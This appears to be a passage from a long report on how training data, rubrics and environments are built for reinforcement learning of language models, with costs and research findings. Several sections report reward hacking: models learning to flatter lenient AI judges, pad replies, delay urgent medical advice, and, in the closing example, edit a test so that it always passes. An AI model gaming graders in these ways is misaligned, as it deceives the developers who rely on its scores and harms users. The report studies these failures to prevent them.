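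*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can build new abilities by getting better at simpler ones. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It will complete all ten in about one attempt in 1,000, so a test with 128 attempts would probably miss the full solution, even though every step is within the model's ability. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed about 60% of the time.

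*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared a model trained with reinforcement learning to its base model. The researchers had the base model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Making the base model's likeliest solutions even more likely did not consistently recover the gain on AIME problems. So the base model could already produce most of a solution, but it ranked the wrong continuation highest at a few important points, and strengthening its existing rankings would not have fixed that.

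These results suggest that short runs mostly improve reliability, and that longer runs or well-ordered problems can sometimes extend what a model can do. Greater reliability is valuable in itself, because someone who asks a question usually can't pick out the right answer from 128 attempts. For problems the model never solves, an expert's worked solution may be worth more to buyers of human data than the answer key, because the model can learn a new method by imitating it.

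### When random rewards work

One result raised doubts about how much some of these gains depended on the answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-weight mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with rewards assigned at random. The model's accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, the 500 problems that OpenAI had held back in its step-labelling project. With rewards based on correct answers, the gain was 29.1 points, so the answer key accounted for less than 8 points of it.

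Random rewards should not, on average, push a model in any particular direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, which can leave a slight bias towards whatever the model already tends to do. The Qwen model tended to reason in the style of computer code, which helped it with mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the same training did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, and made some worse.

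Another explanation is that the model had seen the test before. The Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. Most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also point out that several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, report lower starting scores for their models than the official or standardised tests do, which makes the improvement look larger.

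*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, and some found gains outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on strings of random tokens. For OLMo 2, Qwen and Llama models, the results depended sharply on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction apparently prompts useful behaviour that random updates can then reinforce. The researchers therefore suggest using random rewards to measure how much ability a model has but doesn't normally show.

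A 20-point rise on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a set of problems and answers is good. A laboratory choosing between suppliers would learn more by also training a second model with random rewards and testing both models on problems written after the base model's training data was collected. R1 does well on new problems. On the 2025 AIME, it solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on average, while DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but more conventional post-training, solved 3.3. Contamination could not easily produce a gap that large on a new exam.

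### Work without an answer key

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. Programs like Lean can now check proofs written in their own formal languages, but there is no equivalent for most writing. Guo and colleagues say that a reliable reward is hard to build for tasks like writing. For these tasks, they trained R1 on supervised data that people had helped to make, and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

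Their AI judge, which compared a model's answer with a reference answer, worked well when the answer was a phrase or a sentence, but less well for long or open-ended writing, where many different answers can be good. Similarly, in OpenAI's early results, human judges strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but did not prefer it for some language tasks.

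Most professional work is closer to those language tasks than to the AIME. A program can check whether the cases cited in a lawyer's memo exist, but not whether they support the argument or whether the memo leaves out the most important case.

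## Rubrics that turn expert judgement into a score

An experienced lawyer can say which cases a legal memo should cite and what it should conclude from them. A rubric turns that knowledge into criteria that an AI judge can check. Two quite different memos can both earn full marks, so the task doesn't need a single right answer.

### How a rubric produces a score

A reply's score is usually the share of the rubric's total weight that it earns:

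score = sum of (weight × *m*) / sum of weights

Here *m* is 1 if the judge finds that the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total keeps the score between 0 and 1, however long the list is.

A hypothetical rubric for the earlier request about the unresponsive neighbour has four criteria. Reply A starts by saying to call an ambulance and explains how to check for breathing and give chest compressions, but leaves out the defibrillator. Reply B covers breathing, compressions and the defibrillator, but mentions the ambulance only in its last line.

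| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance in the first two sentences | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Says to start chest compressions if breathing isn't normal | 4 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to check for breathing | 2 | Met | Met |
| Says to send someone for a defibrillator | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Score | 12 | 11/12 = 0.92 | 7/12 = 0.58 |

Each reply misses one criterion, but Reply A scores higher because the one it misses has a low weight. GRPO can use these scores just as it uses right and wrong answers.

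A rubric can also have a single criterion. For the physician's question about the patient at 28°C, the criterion would be that the response gives 30°C as the answer. The score is then 1 or 0, and a program can check the answer, which makes the score a verifiable reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes training against answer keys as a special case of training with rubrics.

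### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether a separate rubric for each prompt could train a model in medicine and science. They gathered about 20,000 prompts with reference answers in each field, then had GPT-4o turn each medical answer into a rubric and OpenAI's o3-mini do the same for the scientific ones. The rubrics had an average of 7.5 criteria each. The two models labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. A reply earned the points for a pitfall by avoiding the error it described.

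One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric gives the most weight to applying the formula and recommending about 150, and less to showing the calculation, using the patient's data and explaining why the first dose is only partial. A lucky guess of 150 would therefore earn only some of the marks, whereas it would earn full marks if only the final number were graded. However, a mistake in the reference answer would carry over into the rubric.

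The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 16 attempts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared two ways of using the rubrics. In separate scoring, the judge marked each criterion and the researchers added up the points with the formula above. In overall scoring, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the reply a single mark from 1 to 10. There were three baselines: a mark from 1 to 10 given without a rubric, a mark from 1 to 10 given after comparing the reply with the reference answer, and scoring against a fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, for every prompt.

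Overall scoring worked best. It raised the trained model's score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond, relative to the judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer. It also beat the judge with the reference answer by a small but consistent margin. Separate scoring makes it easier to see why a reply scored well, but the researchers found fixed weights brittle. The general list did worse than the rubrics for individual prompts because it missed the specific requirements of each question.

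In a further experiment, they trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training method | Score on held-out HealthBench conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
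| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics matched the physicians' rubrics only when the model was given a reference answer. Rubrics written without one gave almost the same result as showing the judge the reference answer and asking for a score. Much of the value therefore seems to come from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, which a developer would still have to pay for.

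The weights mattered less than one might expect. Removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. In another test, judges of several sizes compared a good answer with a deliberately damaged version. All of them picked the good answer more often when they had the rubric, and the smallest judges improved the most.

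GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers both in training and on HealthBench, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from the model learning what this judge accepts. This is less of a concern for the GPQA result because GPQA questions have answer keys.

### Physicians' criteria and Meta's training study

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, is the best-known public example of the format. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the test's 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation.

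An AI judge also has to apply such criteria as a physician would. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. That is within the range of agreement between human graders on HealthBench and a similar professional benchmark, so the strongest judges of early 2026 agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert would.

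Meta used human-written rubrics only indirectly in training. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to follow long lists of instructions, including ones from earlier in a conversation. One request was for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered by duration, with each trail's name in bold, italics and underlining. The supplier Surge provided prompts, thousands of expert-written rubrics, and human verdicts on whether replies met each criterion, with reasons. Meta trained one copy of Llama 4 Maverick on the rubrics to write new ones for the training prompts, and another on the verdicts to judge replies.

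Training on human verdicts raised the judge's agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. Meta then used this judge to train a third copy of the model. The share of test conversations in which the model met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, and its score on MultiChallenge, an outside test of long conversations, rose from 37.4% to 40.3%. People wrote all the rubrics in Meta's own test, so the gain carried over from model-written rubrics to human-written ones.

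Meta also found that partial credit wasn't always helpful. A model rewarded only for meeting every criterion scored 58.1%, compared with 53.6% for one rewarded for the share of criteria it met. The strict reward probably did better partly because it matches how the test counts success. It works only if the model sometimes meets every criterion.

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI combined rubrics with comparisons. According to its technical report on Kimi K2 (2025), the model compared pairs of its own replies against written criteria. Some criteria were general, some were meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of request. Moonshot also kept training the model as a judge on tasks with checkable answers, to ground its judgements of open-ended replies in something objective.

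### Who writes the rubrics

*Feeding the machine* reports, citing people in the data industry, that laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run, containing millions of criteria in total. If each rubric takes ten hours, which writers described as common, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours. At the $85 an hour that Mercor's contractors averaged, that would cost $85 million before the supplier's margin. This is only a rough estimate, because simpler rubrics presumably take less time and sellers have a reason to overstate demand.

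Planning such an order is a large job in itself. Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody said that producing consulting rubrics would start with listing the industries a firm serves, then the kinds of consulting it does in each, and then the reports and analyses that each kind involves.

A language model can write a rubric far more cheaply than a person can, but in January 2026 Kourabi and Patel reported that people still wrote most rubrics and that labs were focusing on human-made data. They expected model-written rubrics to improve, for instance as models consulted reliable databases while writing them.

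Most published training experiments have used model-written rubrics because researchers can rarely afford human-written ones. Their results may therefore apply less well to the rubrics that laboratories buy.

Gunjal and colleagues' experiment is the best argument here for having models write rubrics, since the rubrics models wrote from reference answers slightly outscored the physicians'. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes evidence against it. In one study of 1,147 difficult pairs of replies, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved AI judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The models' criteria tended to cover format and length but miss unstated requirements, such as whether a plan was feasible or safe. In another study, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%.

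These findings are compatible because a model can break a good answer into criteria fairly well but is worse at working out from the question alone what an expert would look for. A developer could therefore pay experts for reference answers, or for corrections to a draft rubric, and leave the rest of the writing to a model.

A narrow task may need very little expert time. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the investment company Vanguard that rewrites users' questions so that a search tool finds the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: whether a rewrite kept the user's intent, kept names and numbers, was specific, and was well formed. Before training, they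 checked that an AI judge using these criteria ranked rewrites as the experts had.

They combined the judge's score with an automatic check of the search results. The attempts at a question differed in score 44% of the time, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward, so GRPO had a usable training signal far more often. The search tool placed the right passage among its top three results up to 6% more often than with pass-or-fail training. The automatic check also gave partial credit, so the experts' criteria don't account for all of the improvement. The test used a model with 1.7 billion weights and general-knowledge questions, not financial documents. One short rubric could cover every question because the task was always the same, whereas medical questions vary so much that Gunjal and colleagues' general list worked poorly.

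### Judges that give credit too easily

A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in a test, because if the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of reply, training makes such replies more common. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias instead of the quality. Human ratings also contain bias and noise, but a model in training makes so many attempts that it is likely to come across whatever the judge gets wrong.

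Mahmoud and colleagues measured how quickly this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had the three frontier models check the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as satisfied. Early in the medical training, all three rejected 39% of these judgements. By the end, they rejected 65%. GPT-4o-mini kept giving higher scores, but the trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

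The wrongly accepted replies fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the reply met only part of a criterion, such as explaining how to check for breathing when the criterion also required a pulse check. In the second, the judge assumed something the reply never stated. In the third, the judge accepted a related idea in place of the required one. *MetaRubric* (2026) adds that judges can give high marks to empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content is missing altogether. Meta's model learned to write that "all instructions are followed" in its replies.

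The most direct remedy is a better judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, the frontier models rejected only 15 to 21% of new credits in medicine, with no upward trend. GPT-4o-mini had produced about seven times as many wrong credits. But stronger judges cost more, and a training run may need millions of verdicts. A cheaper option is to train a smaller model as a judge, as Meta did. Yu, Wang and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, 2026) used this approach to raise a judge's accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%, with the combined verdicts of several frontier models as the answer key.

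Yu and colleagues also reduced the number of decisions left to the judge. Their tasks combined images and text, and many criteria had a definite answer, such as the time shown on a clock. For those criteria, a language model picked out only the time stated in the reply, and a program compared it with the correct one. The language model couldn't copy the correct time because it never saw it. On replies designed to fool the system, the false-positive rate was 18.0% with the program and 21.2% without it. Letting the language model see the correct values raised the rate to 22.4%.

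The full method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points, averaged over 15 tests. Several things changed at once in the comparison, including how the criteria were combined into a score, so it is unclear how much the program itself contributed.

Another approach is to vary which criteria count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that a trick that satisfied one criterion didn't raise the score every time. It scored all attempts at a prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep their scores comparable. As graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, this improved the scores of models with 8 billion weights late in training by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science.

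But the method only slowed the decline. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria missing. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and the benefit may be smaller with a judge that makes fewer mistakes.

### Longer answers that miss the point

Even a perfect judge would reward a poor reply if the rubric left out its flaws. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the stronger training judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's replies on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's replies gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual accuracy and 2.91 for conciseness.

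This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for including something, and only 8.6% depended on its being correct or avoiding something. Listing every way an answer could be wrong, rambling or misleading is much harder than listing what it should contain. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench also mostly reward inclusion, but they put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and avoidance, which may be a benefit of having experts write them.

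Long lists of criteria also let a reply make up for a serious omission with many small points. Suppose the developer adds six minor criteria to the neighbour rubric, each with a weight of 1, such as advice to stay calm or to unlock the front door. Reply B, which leaves the ambulance until the last line, meets all six, and Reply A meets none. The total weight is now 18, so Reply B wins with 13/18, or 0.72, against 11/18, or 0.61, for Reply A.

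*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a real case much like this one, in which a trained model wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call 911. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. Its score on the criteria written for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether the reply makes the right decision for the user. Asked about a baby with a fever, the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

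The researchers traced the cause by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an additional medical item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% barely changed the physicians' score, so length alone wasn't the problem.

The remedy was to group the criteria, so that a reply earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in it. In the neighbour example, the ambulance, compressions and breathing check would form one group worth 11 points. Reply A would still score 0.61, while Reply B would lose all 11 points and drop to 7/18, or 0.39. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss. The full method also rewrote each group as a single description and specified a failure, such as delaying urgent care,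 that cancels the group's points. The full method raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8 and the ordinary HealthBench score to 35.0.

The untrained model still scored much better, at 54.1. The researchers attribute this partly to its cautious answers, which contained few bad decisions but left out much of what the detailed criteria required. AI judges produced all these scores, including those on the physicians' criteria. The damage also depended on the subject. In blind comparisons of writing and everyday dialogue, the same judges preferred the model trained with ordinary rubrics to the untrained one.

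Developers can also add criteria for problems they have already seen. Meta added two to every rubric, one against the model praising its own reply and one against it cutting the reply short, and reported that these eliminated the reward hacking it had observed. It gave examples but no measurements. Such criteria work only if someone predicts the problem. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, removing the pitfall criteria did not change the score, and they suggest models are poor at guessing which errors matter most. An experienced physician or lawyer might do better.

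### Qualities that resist itemising

Some work is hard to judge one point at a time. A legal argument can cite the right cases, state the law correctly and address the other side, and still fail to persuade because its parts don't fit together. *Feeding the machine* reports that, according to suppliers, law was a popular subject for rubrics but harder to verify than software or finance.

JudgmentBench, a study described in the survey by Chen and colleagues, compared two ways of grading expert legal work. When graders scored the work with rubrics, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.150 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.908 when they judged the pieces in pairs. The result comes from one set of legal tasks, and better rubrics might narrow the gap, but a few badly worded criteria can't explain a gap this large.

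A milder remedy is to keep the rubric but let the judge give a single overall mark, as in Gunjal and colleagues' best method. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this recovered nearly 40% of the score lost on the physicians' criteria, slightly more than grouping did. The judge can then assess how well the parts work together, but the developer can no longer see exactly which criteria earned the points.

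Rubrics also become less useful as replies get better, because yes-or-no criteria separate bad replies from acceptable ones more easily than good replies from excellent ones. If eight memos all meet every criterion, they get the same score and GRPO gets no training signal from them, even if a senior lawyer would clearly prefer one. A developer could write stricter criteria or ask the lawyer to compare the memos directly. The comparison would capture qualities that nobody had written down, but it would become outdated like any other preference rating.

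## Environments in which models practise tasks

Graders can use a rubric to score a legal memo, but before writing the memo, a lawyer has to find the right contract among thousands of files and may have to ask a colleague which version the client signed. To learn this kind of work, a model has to take actions and see their results. An environment lets it do this in a copy of a program, a website or a company's files, where its mistakes do no harm.

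### The parts of an environment

An environment has a starting state, a set of permitted actions and a way to reset. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. Suppliers divide the product in other ways. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital talk, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's Brendan Foody splits it into worlds (the documents and messages), apps (the software) and tasks.

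In a hypothetical example, an online shop has a bug that applies a discount twice if the customer changes the quantity after entering the code. The starting state is the shop's code from just before a programmer fixed the bug, stored in a container, a sealed package of software that runs the same way on any machine. The instruction is the original bug report, and the model may read and edit files and run commands.

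The model might search the files for "discount", reproduce the error, change four lines and say it has finished. The grader then runs the programmers' tests. The test for the double discount, which failed at the start, must now pass, and the 40 tests that passed at the start must still pass, to check that the repair didn't break anything else. To reset, the training software deletes the container and opens a fresh copy. GRPO compares the attempts in a group, so they all need the same starting state.

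An office task might use a clone of Excel, one of Barber and Denain's examples. Suppose the starting state is a workbook with 5,000 rows of sales, and the instruction asks for a pivot table of revenue by region. The model receives a screenshot or a text description of the page and responds by clicking or typing. Kourabi and Patel describe a tool from the company HUD that carries out each command in the program and returns the result.

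The analyst who designs the task might write "North East" in some rows and "Northeast" in others, because real sales records contain such inconsistencies. A model that doesn't merge the two spellings would report two regions instead of one. The grader compares the model's table with a correct one, and resetting the environment reloads the original workbook.

Some environments keep their state between tasks. *The Training Grounds* (Lee, 2026) describes EnterpriseOps-Gym, which has 164 database tables and 512 tools. A model's actions in one task change the records it finds in the next, as they would in a real office.

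### Coding tasks from old bug fixes

Programmers on GitHub have already produced most of what a coding task needs: a bug report, a repair and tests. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) built an automatic process for turning this material into tasks. They began with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from more than 30,000 projects written mainly in Python.

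They kept a pull request if it resolved one reported problem, the project had accepted it, it changed between 1 and 15 files, and it added or altered a test. About 153,400 met these criteria. Running the old code often requires particular versions of other software, so a language model read each project's installation notes, wrote up to three sets of installation instructions, and revised them when they caused errors. This produced at least one working task in 31% of the projects.

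Finally, the researchers ran the tests with and without the programmer's repair. They kept a task only if at least one test failed without the repair, every failing test passed with it, and the repair broke no other test. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original pull requests, from 3,468 projects.

These checks prove that the programmer's repair passes, but not that the tests would accept a different, equally good repair or that the bug report contains enough information to solve the problem. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on human judgements of similar tasks to predict both. It was right about the tests 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. It was right about the bug reports 79% of the time, compared with 80%, so by this measure its labels for unclear reports were no better than a fixed guess.

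*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) created tasks by adding bugs to 128 software projects that already ran. A language model rewrote functions badly, a program made mechanical changes such as deleting a loop, and another method undid old pull requests. The researchers also combined several bugs to make harder tasks. They kept a bug only if it caused at least one test that had previously passed to fail.

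This gave Yang and colleagues 50,137 tasks for $1,360, or less than 3 cents a task, plus about 20 hours of human work. That sum covered written bug reports for only about 10,000 of the tasks. At 2.54 cents each, reports for the rest would have added about $1,000. Tasks from the same project share one environment, so the collection takes up 295 gigabytes. The researchers estimate that storing a separate environment for each task would take 50 to 150 terabytes.

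To test the tasks, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 8,686 of them, and it succeeded in 36% of its attempts. They then trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to imitate 5,016 of the successes. The Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairing real software, rose from 6.8% to 40.2%. The tasks can therefore produce useful demonstrations, but the researchers didn't use the tasks for reinforcement learning in this experiment.

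In a trial with a smaller model, the kind of bug used in training affected the score, which was 9.2% with bugs made by undoing pull requests and 5.7% with bugs that a language model wrote on request. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) therefore trains a bug-making model on real repairs in reverse, so that it learns to turn correct code into faulty code. The model's two versions produced the more realistic bug in 55.9% and 61.2% of comparisons, a modest advantage.

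The analysts Kourabi and Patel think leading laboratories probably combine both approaches, collecting real bug fixes and then adding artificial bugs to the same projects. Every laboratory can use public code, so private code is worth more. They believe buyers have acquired defunct startups just to get their code.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the tasks behind a leading open model. DeepSeek used about 85,000 of them:

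| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Where the instructions came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools | Language models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real code projects | Existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real programming tool | Existing material |
| General tasks | 4,417 | Built by a language model | Language models |

DeepSeek made the coding tasks much as *SWE-rebench* did, from millions of pairs of bug reports and fixes in several programming languages. For the search tasks, one language model explored obscure subjects and wrote questions, and others tried to answer them. DeepSeek kept a question only if another model confirmed the official answer and found all the other answers wrong.

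A language model created the general tasks. It collected data, wrote tools for using it, and then wrote a simple task with a solution and a program to check solutions. It made the task harder step by step, updating the solution and the checker each time. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search, but checking one is easy. DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

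The tasks were hard even for other companies' models. On a random sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on its first attempt 62% of the time and DeepSeek's previous model 12% of the time.

DeepSeek also tested whether training on the general tasks improved performance on other tasks. It took a fine-tuned version of V3.2 and trained it with reinforcement learning on the general tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three outside tests of using software tools. Reinforcement learning on only search and code did not improve scores on those tests, so the variety of tasks seems to have mattered. DeepSeek didn't compare its general tasks with human-written ones, so the experiment can't show which would have worked better.

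Other teams have published similar methods for research assistants, including Alibaba in its *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) and a university group in *QUEST* (2026). These projects favour tasks that a program or a search can check. The human-made tasks that suppliers describe in 2026 are mostly in professions where work is harder to check.

### Simulated companies

Mercor builds some of its environments around invented companies. Foody says that for a legal environment, lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins write a scenario based on a project they worked on. They then outline everything the company's files would contain, including messages, emails and documents. Each lawyer decides what everyone at the company wrote and to whom. Language models help to fill in the outline, and Mercor loads the result into a clone of Google Workspace.

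In one task, the model must compare a fictional tanker company's maximum liability under a law on oil and petroleum with that of another company. It must find the relevant facts in the files before it can apply the law. The lawyers also write the rubric.

Foody reports that training GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 tasks of this kind raised its score in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. The training used about $500,000 of computing. The score comes from a benchmark made by Mercor, which also sells the data. The benchmark has the same format as the training tasks, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. Foody says the model also improved on tests without such files, but gives no figures in the talk.

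Most simulated companies still lack colleagues who reply. Foody says most people he asks estimate that 60 or 70% of their work involves others, while he guesses that about 1% of AI tests measure this kind of work. Kourabi and Patel describe a simple version, in which a message requesting a change arrives on a copy of Slack halfway through a programming task. A professional can write a colleague's part in advance, but nobody could reply live in thousands of attempts, so a language model would have to play the colleague, using the professional's notes.

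### What tasks and clones cost

The prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews, Kourabi and Patel's report and Foody's talk.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task, usual range | $200 to $2,000 |
| One task, full range at Mercor | $50 to $10,000 |
| One exceptionally complex software task | About $20,000 |
| Clone of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
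| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the shared price |

Labour makes up much of the price of a task. Foody gives the example of a task that takes ten hours at $150 an hour, which costs Mercor $1,500 before its margin. Some tasks take a person up to a month.

Cloning a website or app can be the smaller part of the total cost because many tasks share the clone. If 200 tasks use a $20,000 website, it adds $100 to the cost of each. A $300,000 copy of Slack would add $1,500 to each of the same number of tasks. OpenAI has bought hundreds of cloned websites for ChatGPT Agent, according to Kourabi and Patel. Suppliers often hire developers overseas to build the clones, and quality varies. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many are too buggy to be useful.

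The price of exclusivity affects what suppliers build. A supplier must sell a shared environment to four or five customers to earn as much as it would from one exclusive sale. Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on data that it sells to several customers, and Foody says newer laboratories tend to buy such data. Kourabi and Patel say Anthropic, by contrast, has given many young suppliers exclusive contracts.

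### Whether an expensive task is worth the money

Mechanize, which builds coding environments, argues that laboratories should pay much more for each task because they spend so much on training with it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the computing cost as follows:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $7.50 per attempt

$7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

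$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 per task

They argue that if a laboratory spends $2,400 on computing for a task, it makes little sense to save money by buying a poor task for $100. In August 2025 they predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. The $15 is what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, and the 500,000 tokens were a forecast. Attempts at advanced tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens at the time, which would lower the estimate from $2,400 to $480 per task. Erdil and colleagues attribute the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports groups of 16 for R1-Zero. The total of 64 may still be about right, because a problem can be used more than once in training. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, or roughly 66 per problem if it trained on all of the approximately 80,000 problems that DeepSeek lists.

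The cost of an attempt is less certain. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put it at $0.10 to $1 for a long attempt at a hard programming task. At 100 to 1,000 attempts per task, computing would cost $10 to $1,000. A reader replied that this was too low by a factor of 10 or 100, because a run might involve 10,000 attempts. But the 10,000 figure seems to count every attempt in a run, which usually covers many tasks.

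A lower figure is plausible because many tasks need far fewer than 500,000 tokens and the price customers pay includes the seller's margin. If Grok 4's price was three times the cost of running it, Mechanize's $2,400 would fall to $800. Erdil and colleagues defend the higher figure by arguing that xAI could have sold the same computing power to customers. That argument is sound only when a company has more customers than it can serve.

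The table shows how much the choice matters. It compares a $200 task with a $2,000 one and assumes 320 attempts per task, as Mechanize does. The last column shows how many times as much the model must learn from the $2,000 task to justify its higher total cost.

| Cost of one attempt | Computing per task | Total with a $200 task | Total with a $2,000 task | Learning needed from the $2,000 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
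| $7.50 | $2,400 | $2,600 | $4,400 | 1.7 times as much |
| $1.00 | $320 | $520 | $2,320 | 4.5 times as much |
| $0.10 | $32 | $232 | $2,032 | 8.8 times as much |

A task that costs ten times as much as another has to be only 70% better to be worth the price if Mechanize's figure is right, but almost nine times better if Redwood's lowest figure is right. In the second case, a laboratory would usually do better to buy more of the cheaper tasks.

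Mercor's legal example falls between the two estimates. Spending $500,000 on 1,800 tasks comes to about $280 per task for one run, or about $1,400 if the laboratory used the tasks in five similar runs. Prices have moved some way towards Mechanize's prediction. Foody mentions customers paying $2,000 per task for legal environments, but laboratories still buy cheap tasks too, at the $50 end of Mercor's range. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has a financial interest in its prediction.

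### How a faulty grader teaches cheating

The comparison above assumes that both tasks have sound graders. Training on a task with a faulty grader can make a model worse. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the discount bug. Seven are honest and fail. In the eighth, the model edits the test so that it always passes, and the grader gives it full marks. GRPO then gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, and makes the honest attempts less likely.

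If six honest attempts had also succeeded, the cheating attempt would have received only +0.38. A faulty grader therefore does the most harm on hard tasks, which are also the tasks laboratories pay the most for.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently called resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of an environment. A model might get the right result without doing any of the intended work by looking up the solution online, or by finding the programmer's fix in a later version of the code that someone forgot to remove.

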